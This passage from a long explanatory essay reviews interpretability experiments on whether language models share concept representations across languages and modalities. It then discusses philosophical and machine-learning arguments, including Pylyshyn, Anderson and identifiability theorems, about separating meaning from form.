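| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the activation at the last token seems to contain nothing specific to the translation, so the model still takes both the language and the word from the target prompt. By layer 12 the activation contains the output language, and copying it switches the answer to Italian. The model has not yet retrieved the word to translate, so it later retrieves LEMON from the target prompt. From about layer 17, the copied activation also contains BOOK.

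Language and concept therefore reach the last token at different layers, but they could still depend on each other. If they do, the model has a separate representation of BOOK for each language, such as BOOK-in-German, and needs a separate mechanism for each pair of languages. If they are independent, it represents BOOK the same way in every language.

This patch never produced BOOK in Chinese, because by the time the last token contains BOOK it also contains Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore patched the word being translated, replacing the activation for the French "lemon" with the one for the German "book" at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". This result is consistent with both hypotheses, since a mechanism for translating German into Chinese could have handled the copied activation.

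### Averaging a concept over several languages

To separate the hypotheses, the researchers ran five source prompts for the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They copied the average of the five activations into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z_C + z_ℓ, the average over k languages is

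z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging a concept's representations across five languages leaves the concept part unchanged and mixes only the language parts. If the two are entangled, the average mixes five different representations, and the model should have trouble translating it.

The earlier two-animal example shows why this is a stricter test than comparing distances. In the original code, "dog" and "chien" average to (2, 0, 3), and "cat" and "chat" average to (0, 2, 3), so the concepts remain distinct. With the swap in French, both averages are (1, 1, 3), so averaging removes the difference between DOG and CAT even though English and French still have exactly the same geometry.

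In Llama 2 7B, the average across languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single source prompt did. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including the multilingual Aya 23 8B. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not help, so the improvement seems to come from combining languages.

One weakness is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so the average included an activation for the Chinese word for "book", which was also the correct answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Meanings Meet*. For a French-to-English prompt, for example, they averaged over 42 language pairs that included neither French nor English. They tested 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and counted an answer as correct only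 if the whole word matched. For most pairs of target languages, the patched model produced the right word at least as often as it did in ordinary translation, starting early in training.

Körner and colleagues also inspected the answers by hand, and their examples suggest why averaging can improve the score. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. In ordinary translation the model produced "avocado", but with the average it produced "attorney", the answer in the dataset. With the average it also translated the French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it into English. In these cases averaging removed an ambiguity or prevented copying, but did not make the model better at translating. The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have similar causes. Their argument for independence does not depend on what caused the improvement, because if concept and language were entangled,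 averaging should make translation worse.

Both studies used single nouns, and Dumas and colleagues chose ones that are easy to picture. Translation may also favour a finding of independence, because it mainly requires the part of a meaning that two languages share. In one other task, Dumas and colleagues asked the model to define a word that they had replaced with the averaged activation. Its definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote for the word itself, or slightly closer. The researchers did not test concepts closely tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

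The order in which language and concept appear may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts. Even a model with a single concept of a person or place may recall a fact about them in one language but not in another.

### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then tried to change the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language separately. Each time, they suppressed one group of the model's features and activated another group from a different prompt.

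| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features activated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small size | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Signs of the original language | Signs of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

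All three changes worked. The changes of operation and operand are better evidence for shared representations than the change of language, because features taken from an English prompt produced a French answer when inserted into the French prompt and a Chinese answer when inserted into the Chinese one.

A successful swap of this kind proves that the model can take a concept or an operation from a prompt in one language and use it in another, but the model may not normally rely on the shared features alone. As noted earlier, only 10 of the 27 multilingual features appeared in the simplified diagrams for all three languages, so the model may rely on them to different degrees in each language.

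The strength of the intervention is another reason for caution. To change the operation, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt, although the answer began to change at about four times. If the effect grew in proportion to the activation, these features at their normal strength would provide only about a quarter of the effect needed to start changing the answer. The rest would have to come from features the researchers did not include, or from parts of the computation that their method does not explain. One such part is attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, which the antonym features influence in this example.

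Activations this strong may also exceed the range found in ordinary text, so later layers could respond to them in unusual ways. But the answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages, which suggests a common mechanism, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a correct Chinese synonym. The patches in the BOOK and LEMON experiments avoid the problem of unusually strong activations because they copy activations without amplifying them, although a model would not normally compute an average over five languages.

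The example may not be typical either. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from the successful ones, and they estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The parts that affect the answer and the parts that stay the same

An activation can also carry more than the concept a researcher wants to transfer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied this in attention heads, the components that carry out attention within a layer. They tested four models on seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, using open-ended questions in two languages and multiple-choice questions in English.

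They ranked the heads by effect on the answer and by invariance. They measured a head's effect by copying its output into prompts whose examples they had scrambled and checking whether the correct answer became more likely. They measured invariance by testing how consistently a head's outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of language or format. The two lists of top twenty heads shared at most four heads in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

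For each list, the researchers summed the outputs of the top heads to make a vector. They added this vector to Llama 3.1 70B's activations for a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without the vector, the model usually began the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, with the increase in percentage points.

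| Source of the vector | Heads with the largest effect | Most invariant heads |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French antonym (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The heads with the largest effect transferred the language or format of the source prompts along with the relation. The invariant heads transferred the relation with less of the source language or format, but they usually had a weaker effect when the source and target prompts had the same format. A representation can therefore be similar across languages and formats yet contribute little to the answer, and the components that contribute most depend heavily on how the question is presented.

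This does not contradict the experiment with "small". Lindsey and colleagues transferred selected features instead of the whole output of several heads, and their prompts had the same format in all three languages.

### Whether models think in English

If a model has a shared representation of a concept, that representation might itself be English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. The model's final step converts an activation into probabilities for the next token, and the study used a method called the logit lens to apply that step to earlier layers. When the 80-layer version translated words into Chinese, the first forty layers gave no clear answer. In layers 41 to 70, the English version of the correct word had a higher probability than the Chinese one, and in the last ten layers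 the Chinese one had the higher probability. In an example from a smaller version, the French "fleur" became "flower" before it became the Chinese word.

The logit lens can express an activation only as words, so this result can look like translation through English even if the model isn't translating. Suppose that in the example with two animals, a model computes (2, 0, 2), which is not the vector for any word. The nearest word is "dog", at a distance of 1, while "chien" is 3 away, so a search for the nearest word would return English even though the vector belongs to neither language. (The logit lens uses dot products instead of distances, but it also has to return a word.) Wendler and colleagues found that much of each middle-layer activation lay in directions with little relevance to the next token, which the logit lens cannot detect. They concluded that the model works with concepts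 that are biased towards English, not with English words.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared first. For Mandarin, it did for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41 per cent in the more multilingual Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and articles seldom did in Aya and Llama 3.1.

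Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to their activations. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. The researchers argue that if the representation were universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

A shared representation could still produce this result if the models had seen more English and so learned it more precisely. An English vector would then be a less noisy estimate of the direction all the languages share. Other experiments found less of an advantage for English. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, made Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative using the difference between activations for "Good" and "Bad". In Llama 3, the English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. Körner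 and colleagues patched in activations from prompts that only asked the model to copy an English word. When the output language was Russian or Chinese, these activations did no better than the average over other languages.

Wu and colleagues hypothesized that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their language or type, and named the hypothesis after the proposed hub in the human brain. They also suggested that this shared space is closest to the main language of the training data. The middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese even when it was processing English, which supports this. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear intermediate language. The logit lens mostly returned symbols with no obvious meaning, although translations still had more similar activations than unrelated sentences.

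Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar position for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They consider its middle-layer features genuinely multilingual but find that English is the default output. The features that lead the model to say "large" are connected more strongly to the English word than to its translations. To answer in another language, the model relies more on additional features for saying a particular word in that language.

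### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Llama, Baichuan and BLOOM differ in much more than their training languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes a more controlled test. The researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 per cent of the text. They trained another model on the same languages without English.

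They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p_ℓ is language ℓ's share of the activity, the score is the entropy −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ, scaled from 0 for a feature active in one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five. A feature equally active in French and German and inactive in the other three would score 0.43. In all the 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers, and the model trained without English showed the same pattern.

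A model can therefore develop shared features without English or any other dominant language. English still had some influence. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77 to 84 per cent. This supports Wu's view that English shapes the shared space in most models because of their training data.

The entropy scores measure only when features are active. To test whether the features affect the output, the researchers replaced the late-layer features for one language with those for another. Words in the new language became more likely, but producing exactly the right word usually required further changes or a search for the right intervention strength. The 12-layer models were also very small, with about 178 million parameters, and the four-layer models, which were smaller still, did not show the peak in the middle.

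### A default language before the content

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended patching from words to whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As controls, they copied the activation for a different sentence, or an average over many sentences. If a control has the same effect as the matching sentence's activation, the effect cannot come from the content of that sentence.

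In Gemma 3 4B, copying activations from a run that translated into English began to switch another run's output to English at about layer 16. Activations from a different sentence worked just as well. The content began to matter one layer later. In a reading test with four possible answers, copying activations from a successful run on the same question gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. When the activations came from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

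Switches to languages other than English mostly began at layers 22 to 24 and were less successful. At most 44 per cent of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, and only 12 per cent from Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, to Swedish. The researchers found the same order in two other models.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Switch between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
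| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages were less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English was gradual and the matching sentence already had a small advantage at layer 13.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that a model first sets English as a default, then adds the content, and selects the requested language near the end. This fits the English words that Wendler and colleagues found in middle layers. The signal at layer 16 carried nothing specific to the sentence, so some of what looks like thinking in English may be a setting for the output language.

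However, the activations that caused the early switch came from prompts that asked for English. This shows that a request for English takes effect early, but not that a model asked for Khmer goes through an English stage first. Qian and Scherrer's other evidence comes from the logit lens, which has the limitations described above. In Dumas's experiment, copying a single activation could switch the answer to Italian from layer 12 of 32, well before the concept had arrived, so the late appearance of other languages may depend on the model or the task. Qian and Scherrer also patched only the last token, and the model may store the content earlier at other positions.

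The same paper also tested two ways of switching Gemma's output to English. Copying a whole activation at the layer where the switch began changed 76 to 97 per cent of outputs to English. Changing the features that a sparse autoencoder had associated with each language left the figure at 0 to 5 per cent, no higher than without any intervention. Researchers who count only shared features of this kind could therefore miss a signal that controls the output.

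### Numbers, pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues extended the semantic hub hypothesis to inputs other than ordinary sentences. The activations for "5+3" were more similar to those for "five plus three" than to those for unrelated sums. Activations for photographs were also more similar to those for their own captions than to those for unrelated captions, and the same was true of sounds and their labels. After a comma in a list of numbers in the programming language Python, the logit lens tended to favour "and", a word that might come next in an English list.

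They then used English words to change how models processed these inputs. In sums such as "4=1+3", they lowered the number after the plus sign by adding a vector based on the difference between "two" and "three". The model then completed the sum as "4=1+2+1", at rates that reached 90 per cent or more. It added 1 to keep the sum correct, so the intervention did more than change one token.

To test pictures, the researchers showed Chameleon, a model that accepts images and text, an image with two colours. They replaced the activations for one colour with the vector for the name of a third, and asked which two colours the image contained. At the best layers, the model named the new colour and the unchanged one in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases. Simply making the model more likely to repeat the inserted word would not explain why it replaced only the colour at the altered position.

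In the test with sounds, SALMONN, a model that accepts audio, had to answer whether the animal in a recording was a mammal. Adding the difference between the representations of a mammal's name and a non-mammal's name shifted the answer towards "yes" or "no" as expected. The answer was not an animal's name, so the model could not have produced this result by repeating the name either.

In these experiments the intervention changed the model's answers, which is evidence that was missing when researchers found text features responding to pictures. But Wu and colleagues replaced the activation for a picture with a vector for a word. The model could use the word in that position even if pictures normally produce something quite different. A closer equivalent of the experiment with BOOK and LEMON would copy the activation for a photograph of a dog into a written question about a cat, and test whether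 the model then answered about dogs.

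## Arguments and theorems on separating meaning from form

Experiments can show whether a person or a model separates meaning from form in a particular task. Theorists have argued about whether every mind that can describe a picture needs a code that is neither pictorial nor verbal, and about what kinds of data could reveal such a code. Some doubt that anything would be left of a meaning if its form were removed.

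### The argument for a common code

Zenon Pylyshyn's 1973 article *What the Mind’s Eye Tells the Mind’s Brain* holds that people's knowledge consists of abstract structures that they cannot consciously inspect, and that these are more like descriptions than pictures. One of his arguments for this starts from the fact that people can describe what they see and draw what they read. Its second step is implicit:

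1. People can turn mental pictures into words, and words into mental pictures.
2. Pictures and words are too unlike for people to turn one directly into the other.
3. People must therefore use a third code, which resembles neither.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, objected that requiring a third code to translate between any two unlike codes leads to an infinite regress, because translating pictures into the third code would require a fourth, and so on. If pictures can be translated directly into the third code, then direct translation between unlike codes is possible, and pictures might also be translated directly into words.

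Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception?*, replied that the number of possible pictures and descriptions is unlimited, so people cannot have learned each match separately. They must have a general procedure that analyses both the description and the scene and matches their parts. The simplest assumption is that both analyses use the same code. He added that people readily forget how they learned something, which suggests that memory does not depend on any one sense.

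This reply avoids the regress but weakens the conclusion, because a common code is now only the simplest option. Pylyshyn conceded that there might be more than one intermediate code. The simplicity of a common code also depends on how many codes it connects. Direct translation among n codes takes n(n − 1) translators, one for each direction of each pair. A common code takes 2n, one into it and one out of it for each code. Pictures and words alone therefore need two translators if translated directly, but four if translated through a common code. The numbers are equal for three codes, and a common code needs fewer translators for four or more. The argument from economy is therefore stronger for a multilingual language model than for Pylyshyn's original case, unless people need to analyse pictures and sentences into the common code for other reasons.

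Anderson also described how a mind could work without such a code. Pylyshyn had argued that a picture of a chessboard cannot represent a relation such as one piece attacking another. In Anderson's alternative, the mind stores fragments of the picture and links them to strings of words such as "knight attacks king". The strings get their meaning from the processes that use them. Anderson also explained without such a code Sachs's finding that listeners soon forget a sentence's wording. Listeners might remember a picture of the event, or convert every sentence into the active voice before storing it.

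Pylyshyn's abstract code consists of propositions. Anderson defines a proposition as something that is more abstract than any sentence expressing it, can be true or false, and follows rules for how its parts combine. Some theorists also require a sentence and all its paraphrases and translations to express the same proposition, though Anderson notes that this requirement is disputed. A theory with this requirement assumes that meaning stays the same across wordings and languages, so the theory cannot be evidence for that claim.

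### Anderson's proof that formats can mimic each other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes two debates that psychologists were having at the same time. One was about whether pictures and words share a code or have two codes, as in Paivio's theory. The other was about whether mental images are like pictures or like descriptions. Anderson proved a result that affects both debates.

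He divides any theory of how people perform a task into three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns the final state into a response. Suppose that a rival theory uses a different format, and that a function f converts each state of the original theory into the corresponding state of the rival. The rival can then use these processes, where the operation on the right comes first:

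E* = f E, T* = f T f⁻¹, D* = D f⁻¹

At each step, the rival converts its state back into the original format, does what the original theory would do, and converts the result again. Over a whole task, the conversions cancel:

D* T* E* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E

Both theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. The rival theory doesn't need to include these conversions as literal steps, because a simpler process often gives the same result. Anderson's example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, as if they were turning a mental picture.

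| Process | Picture theory | Description theory |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | A grid of filled and empty cells | A list of lines, lengths and angles, with the letter's tilt |
| Transformation | Turn the grid by a small angle | Change the recorded tilt by a small angle |
| Decoding | Compare the upright grid with a stored letter | Compare the list with a stored description |

If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds, the picture theory and the description theory both predict that a letter tilted by 90 degrees will take 180 milliseconds to turn upright. Both theories need the extra assumption that rotation is gradual. A single subtraction could correct the tilt recorded in a description, so changing it nine times may seem arbitrary, and Kosslyn and Pomerantz made a similar objection to description theories. But a computer can also turn a picture by 180 degrees in one step, so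 the objection applies just as much to picture theories.

The proof requires that the inverse of f be computable and that the rival theory preserve every distinction the original makes. The rival may make further distinctions as long as its processes do not use them. A theory with separate codes for a picture of a dog and the word "dog" can therefore mimic a single-code theory by treating both codes alike, but a single-code theory cannot explain how people remember which of the two they saw unless it adds a record of the form. Matching response times also requires each step in the rival theory to take as long as its counterpart. Anderson allowed theorists to assume whatever speeds this required, because too little was known about the brain to rule them out.

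Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that an invertible function relates the states of competing theories, and held that different representations can produce qualitatively different performance. Herbert Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, uses the Necker cube as an example where no such function exists. People can see this line drawing of a transparent cube with either of two faces in front. Anyone who knows which face is in front can reconstruct the drawing, but the drawing does not reveal which face a viewer sees in front. A theory that stored only the lines could not mimic a person who reports which face they see in front. Anderson's conditions exclude this case, so it shows a limit of the theorem without refuting it.

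Simon also distinguishes informational equivalence, where each representation can be constructed from the other, from computational equivalence, where drawing the same conclusions from them also takes about the same amount of work. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, with one line dividing it into two squares and another joining opposite corners. To find out whether the lines cross, a person could prove it from axioms, solve two equations, or make a drawing and look. All three methods start from the same information, but for most people the drawing is by far the easiest. A theorist can use Anderson's mimic to hide such a difference only by assuming that its harder operations run faster, and should then have to keep the same speeds for every other task.

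Pylyshyn similarly required any explanation to separate the fixed properties of the mind from those that vary between tasks, and to offer independent evidence for the fixed ones. This rules out adjusting a theory's processes for each new experiment, but it doesn't defeat Anderson's proof. If the original theory has one fixed set of processes for every task, the conversion in Anderson's proof gives the rival theory a fixed set too.

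Anderson accepted that efficiency and simplicity might show how many codes the mind uses, though not whether those codes are pictures or propositions. The two criteria conflict, because a single code is simpler but several can be more efficient. Programming languages, for example, have separate formats for grids, strings and lists because each makes certain operations faster. Anderson found this a compelling argument that people have separate spatial, verbal and abstract codes. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, warns against assuming that the brain is efficient. He cites an experiment by Sternberg (1966) in which people saw up to six digits and then judged whether a test digit had been among them. Response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the test digit's position in it, which suggests that people kept searching after they had found the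 digit.

### Whether brain data and interventions escape the proof

Buller concludes that researchers can choose between computational theories that predict the same behaviour only if the states in those theories correspond to types of brain state. Anderson also allowed that physiological data could decide between such theories, but he thought decisive data unlikely. The main physiological evidence at the time was that damage to the right side of the brain tended to impair spatial tasks, and damage to the left side verbal ones. Anderson pointed out that the right side might store propositions about visual things, or contain only the procedures for spatial tasks.

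Brain imaging later made the question easier to study. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) considered knowledge about the brain crucial for settling the debate over imagery. Kosslyn (2003) argued that people can process patterns in mental images much as they process the corresponding patterns in perception. But Anderson had already noted that imagery and perception could share a format that is not pictorial, because perception itself might end in a description.

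Interventions fall outside Anderson's proof more clearly. The proof covers theories that researchers test only by presenting stimuli and recording responses, and changing an internal state provides another kind of evidence. In the earlier example with two animals, the original code and the code with a swap in French could both support perfect translation, but averaging over the two languages preserves the animal's identity only in the original code. The function f matches individual states, but it need not match the average of two states to the average of their counterparts. Averaging activations over several languages therefore allowed Dumas and colleagues to distinguish between codes that would have produced the same translations.

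Researchers can also read a model's activations directly instead of inferring the format from behaviour, but they still have to decide what the activations represent. Mace and Roskies raise this problem for neuroscience in an exchange that continues in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*. They argue that researchers must assign a content before they can identify the neural signals that carry it, because researchers find those signals by looking for activity that correlates with a variable they have chosen, such as a feature of the stimulus. Similarly, an activation counts as a representation of BOOK partly because the researchers chose prompts about books.

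### What unlabelled data cannot recover

Machine learning theorists study whether data alone can determine which part of a representation is the meaning. They call this a problem of identifiability. A hidden factor is identifiable if any two models that fit the data perfectly must agree about it.

Locatello and colleagues gave a negative answer for one case in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. They assume that hidden factors z₁, …, z_d generate each observation x, that there are at least two factors, and that the factors are independent:

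p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d)

A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on just one factor. The theorem states that for any such set of factors z, there is another set, f(z), that has the same distribution but in which every factor depends on all the factors in z. Both sets can generate the same observations, so no method can identify the true set from the observations alone, even with unlimited data.

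Suppose that photographs of dogs differ in only two ways, the size of the dog (z₁) and the brightness of the picture (z₂), and that both follow independent bell curves with the same spread. Define two new factors:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

On a graph, this rotates a round cloud of points by 45 degrees and reflects it, so the cloud looks the same. The new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve. But if the dog's size increases by 1, both u and v increase by about 0.71. People would find size and brightness a more natural description, but that preference does not come from the distribution of the photographs.

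Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of separating factors in practice. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they note that the theorem covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Concept and language are not independent in real text, since German texts mention Bavarian towns more often than Korean texts do. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the structure of real data may lead some methods to the correct factors.

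Such a method needs an assumption that favours one description over another. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at a time. If this is true of the real factors, rotating them usually gives features that are active together more often, so a search for sparse features can favour the original factors. The assumption doesn't seem to determine every feature, since Paulo and Belrose found many differences between autoencoders trained on the same activations.

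### What paired data can recover

Pairs of observations with the same meaning provide more information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved this for two versions of the same kind of input in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). Their setup is

x = f(c, s), x′ = f(c, s′)

Here c is the content, which is the same in both versions, and s is the style, which can change. The versions might be two copies of a photograph with different colours. The content may influence the style. An encoder g then learns to minimise

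average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term rewards similar outputs for the two versions. The entropy H measures how spread out the outputs are, and including it prevents the encoder from making the two outputs match by giving every input the same output. At the minimum, g(x) = h(c), where h is invertible, so the encoder keeps all of the content and none of the style.

Daunhawer and colleagues extended this to different modalities in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023). A picture x₁ and a text x₂ now come from different processes:

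x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁), x₂ = f₂(c, s′, m₂)

The new terms, m₁ and m₂, are factors that exist in only one modality, such as camera noise in the picture. Each modality has its own encoder. Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, again recovers the shared content. Simulations and tests on pairs of images and texts support the theorem.

Both theorems rely on strong assumptions:

- The hidden factors vary continuously, and almost every combination of them can occur.
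- Each observation fully determines the factors that produced it, so f, f₁ and f₂ are invertible.
- The content is exactly the same in both members of every pair.
- Every style factor changes in at least some pairs.
- The encoder's output has as many dimensions as the content, and training reaches the exact minimum with unlimited data.

Real captions violate some of these assumptions. The choice between DOG and CAT is discrete, and a caption consisting of an ambiguous word, such as the French "avocat" (lawyer or avocado), does not determine its content. The theorems also allow h to mix different parts of the content. If the content includes the kind of animal and its colour, every coordinate of the output may depend on both. Pairing therefore isolates the shared content without separating the concepts within it.

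"Content" in these theorems means whatever the pairs hold constant. If a photograph of a brown dog on a beach is paired with the caption "a dog", only the animal is content. If the caption is "a brown dog on a beach", the colour and the place are content too. If the photograph is paired with a recoloured copy of itself, colour is style. Words visible in the picture are also content if the captions repeat them. The person who assembles the pairs therefore decides what counts as meaning, and the theorems show that a learner can recover it.

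In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied captions that omit or misreport some properties of a picture. Under their assumptions, contrastive training captures exactly the properties that the captions neither omit nor misreport.

None of these theorems covers a language model that learns mainly by predicting the next token, so they do not explain why such a model would develop a shared representation, if it does. Its training text may include some translations, but nothing in training explicitly rewards similar activations for "dog" and "chien".

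### Whether form is part of the meaning

The theorems assume that two forms share some content that exists apart from both. *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (Lawrence Barsalou, 1999), a central work in grounded cognition, challenges the related assumption that knowledge requires an amodal code, one not tied to any sense. Barsalou argued that knowing what a dog is includes knowing how dogs look, sound and move. In his account, people store this knowledge in the brain systems for perception and action, and they understand the word "dog" by partly reactivating it. Which parts become active depends on the situation, so a bark might call up a dog's sound and a photograph its shape.

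Barsalou also objected that amodal symbols have an arbitrary relation to what they stand for, and that their defenders had not explained how perception produces them. Pylyshyn, who defended an amodal code, agreed that a system needs perception to know what it is talking about. He imagined a program that could hold a conversation but had no senses. If all its words were replaced, it might converse just as sensibly about an entirely different topic, even though only its labels would have changed. But a symbol can be connected to perception without being perceptual, so the need for perception does not establish that the code is perceptual.

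Defenders of amodal concepts can also accept that people reactivate sights and sounds. Edouard Machery proposed in 2016 that people have amodal concepts but sometimes offload a task to their perceptual systems. Someone asked whether a pony is taller than a Great Dane might picture both animals because that is the easiest way to answer. Activity in visual areas would then show how they answered, but not how they store the concept PONY.

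The dispute is hard to settle partly because "amodal" has several meanings. It can describe a representation that:

- lies outside the sensory and motor areas of the brain
- responds to input from several senses
- has a format unlike that of any sense
- has an arbitrary relation to what it stands for

A neuron that responds to both Halle Berry's photograph and her written name is amodal in the second sense. It may not be amodal in the third sense if it responds to the name because the patient pictures her face. Haimovici (2018) reviewed the criteria for distinguishing modal from amodal representations and argued that they were inadequate.

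Grounded cognition does not necessarily contradict William James's claim, because a visual code can also be invariant. The claim faces a more serious problem if a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" reactivate different parts of what a person knows about dogs, because the two would then share only some of their meaning.

A more direct challenge is that a word and its usual translation may not mean quite the same thing. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) used word vectors computed from text to compare 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They tested whether a word's closest neighbours in one language matched those of its translation in another. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. The match was better between languages whose speakers lived closer together, shared a history or had similar cultures.

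These results cast some doubt on the expectation that concrete words have the most similar meanings across languages. However, word vectors reflect which words occur in similar contexts. If people in two countries write about dogs differently, the vectors for their words for "dog" will differ even if both words refer to the same animals. That is a difference in meaning only if meaning includes people's associations with a thing as well as what the word refers to. Either way, experimenters should not expect a perfect match between "dog" and its translations, even in a system that represents meaning independently of language.

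### A pun, a shade of red, a map and a grandmother

A pun depends on the form of a word. In the experiment with picture puns, a drawing of a padlock stood for a lock of hair, which works because English uses "lock" for both. French has "serrure" for a lock on a door and "mèche" for a lock of hair, so a literal translation loses the joke. A French speaker can learn how it works from an explanation that the two English words sound alike, but doesn't discover the second meaning through the sound of the first. Within English, the pun works in both speech and writing. In the terms of the theorems, it is therefore part of the content if the pairs consist of spoken and written English, but not if they consist of English sentences and their French translations.

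A precise shade of red raises a different difficulty, because the word "red" covers many shades and a colour sample shows only one. Pylyshyn cites Berlin and Kay's finding that colour terms form a hierarchy, in which languages with more terms include those found in languages with fewer. More words would narrow the range but not fix the shade. A computer, however, can specify the colour of a patch on a particular screen with three numbers, such as 200, 16 and 46, for the strength of its red, green and blue light. In Simon's terms, the numbers and the patch are informationally equivalent for that screen. They are not computationally equivalent for people, who can compare two patches at a glance but can seldom picture a shade from three numbers.

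The same distinction applies to a map and its description. Kosslyn and Pomerantz compared a map of cities with a table of the distances between them. They thought the map made it easier to see whether three cities lay on a straight line, and the table made it easier to find the length of a route. Anderson replied that this depends on the processes available. If the distances between three cities are 100, 150 and 250 miles, the cities must lie on a line, because the two shorter distances add up to the longest. He also noted that the table does not show which way is north. It also cannot distinguish a map from its mirror image. Comparisons of shared geometry leave out the same information. Adding compass directions to the table would restore it, so in this case the meaning can be separated from the form, though some questions then take more work to answer.

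Kinship terms show that languages can divide the same facts differently. Swedish speakers normally call a mother's mother *mormor* and a father's mother *farmor*. Someone translating "my grandmother" into Swedish has to find out which one the speaker means, and translating *mormor* as "grandmother" loses that information. "Maternal grandmother" preserves it, but sounds more formal and emphasizes a distinction that Swedish speakers make without effort. Kinship terms can still match well in Thompson's study, because the measure compares words' neighbours, and words for relatives tend to have other words for relatives as neighbours in any language. Speakers of both languages can also combine MOTHER, FATHER and PARENT OF to describe the same woman. A system could therefore represent her relationship to the speaker in the same way for both languages, even though English has no single everyday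 word for *mormor*.
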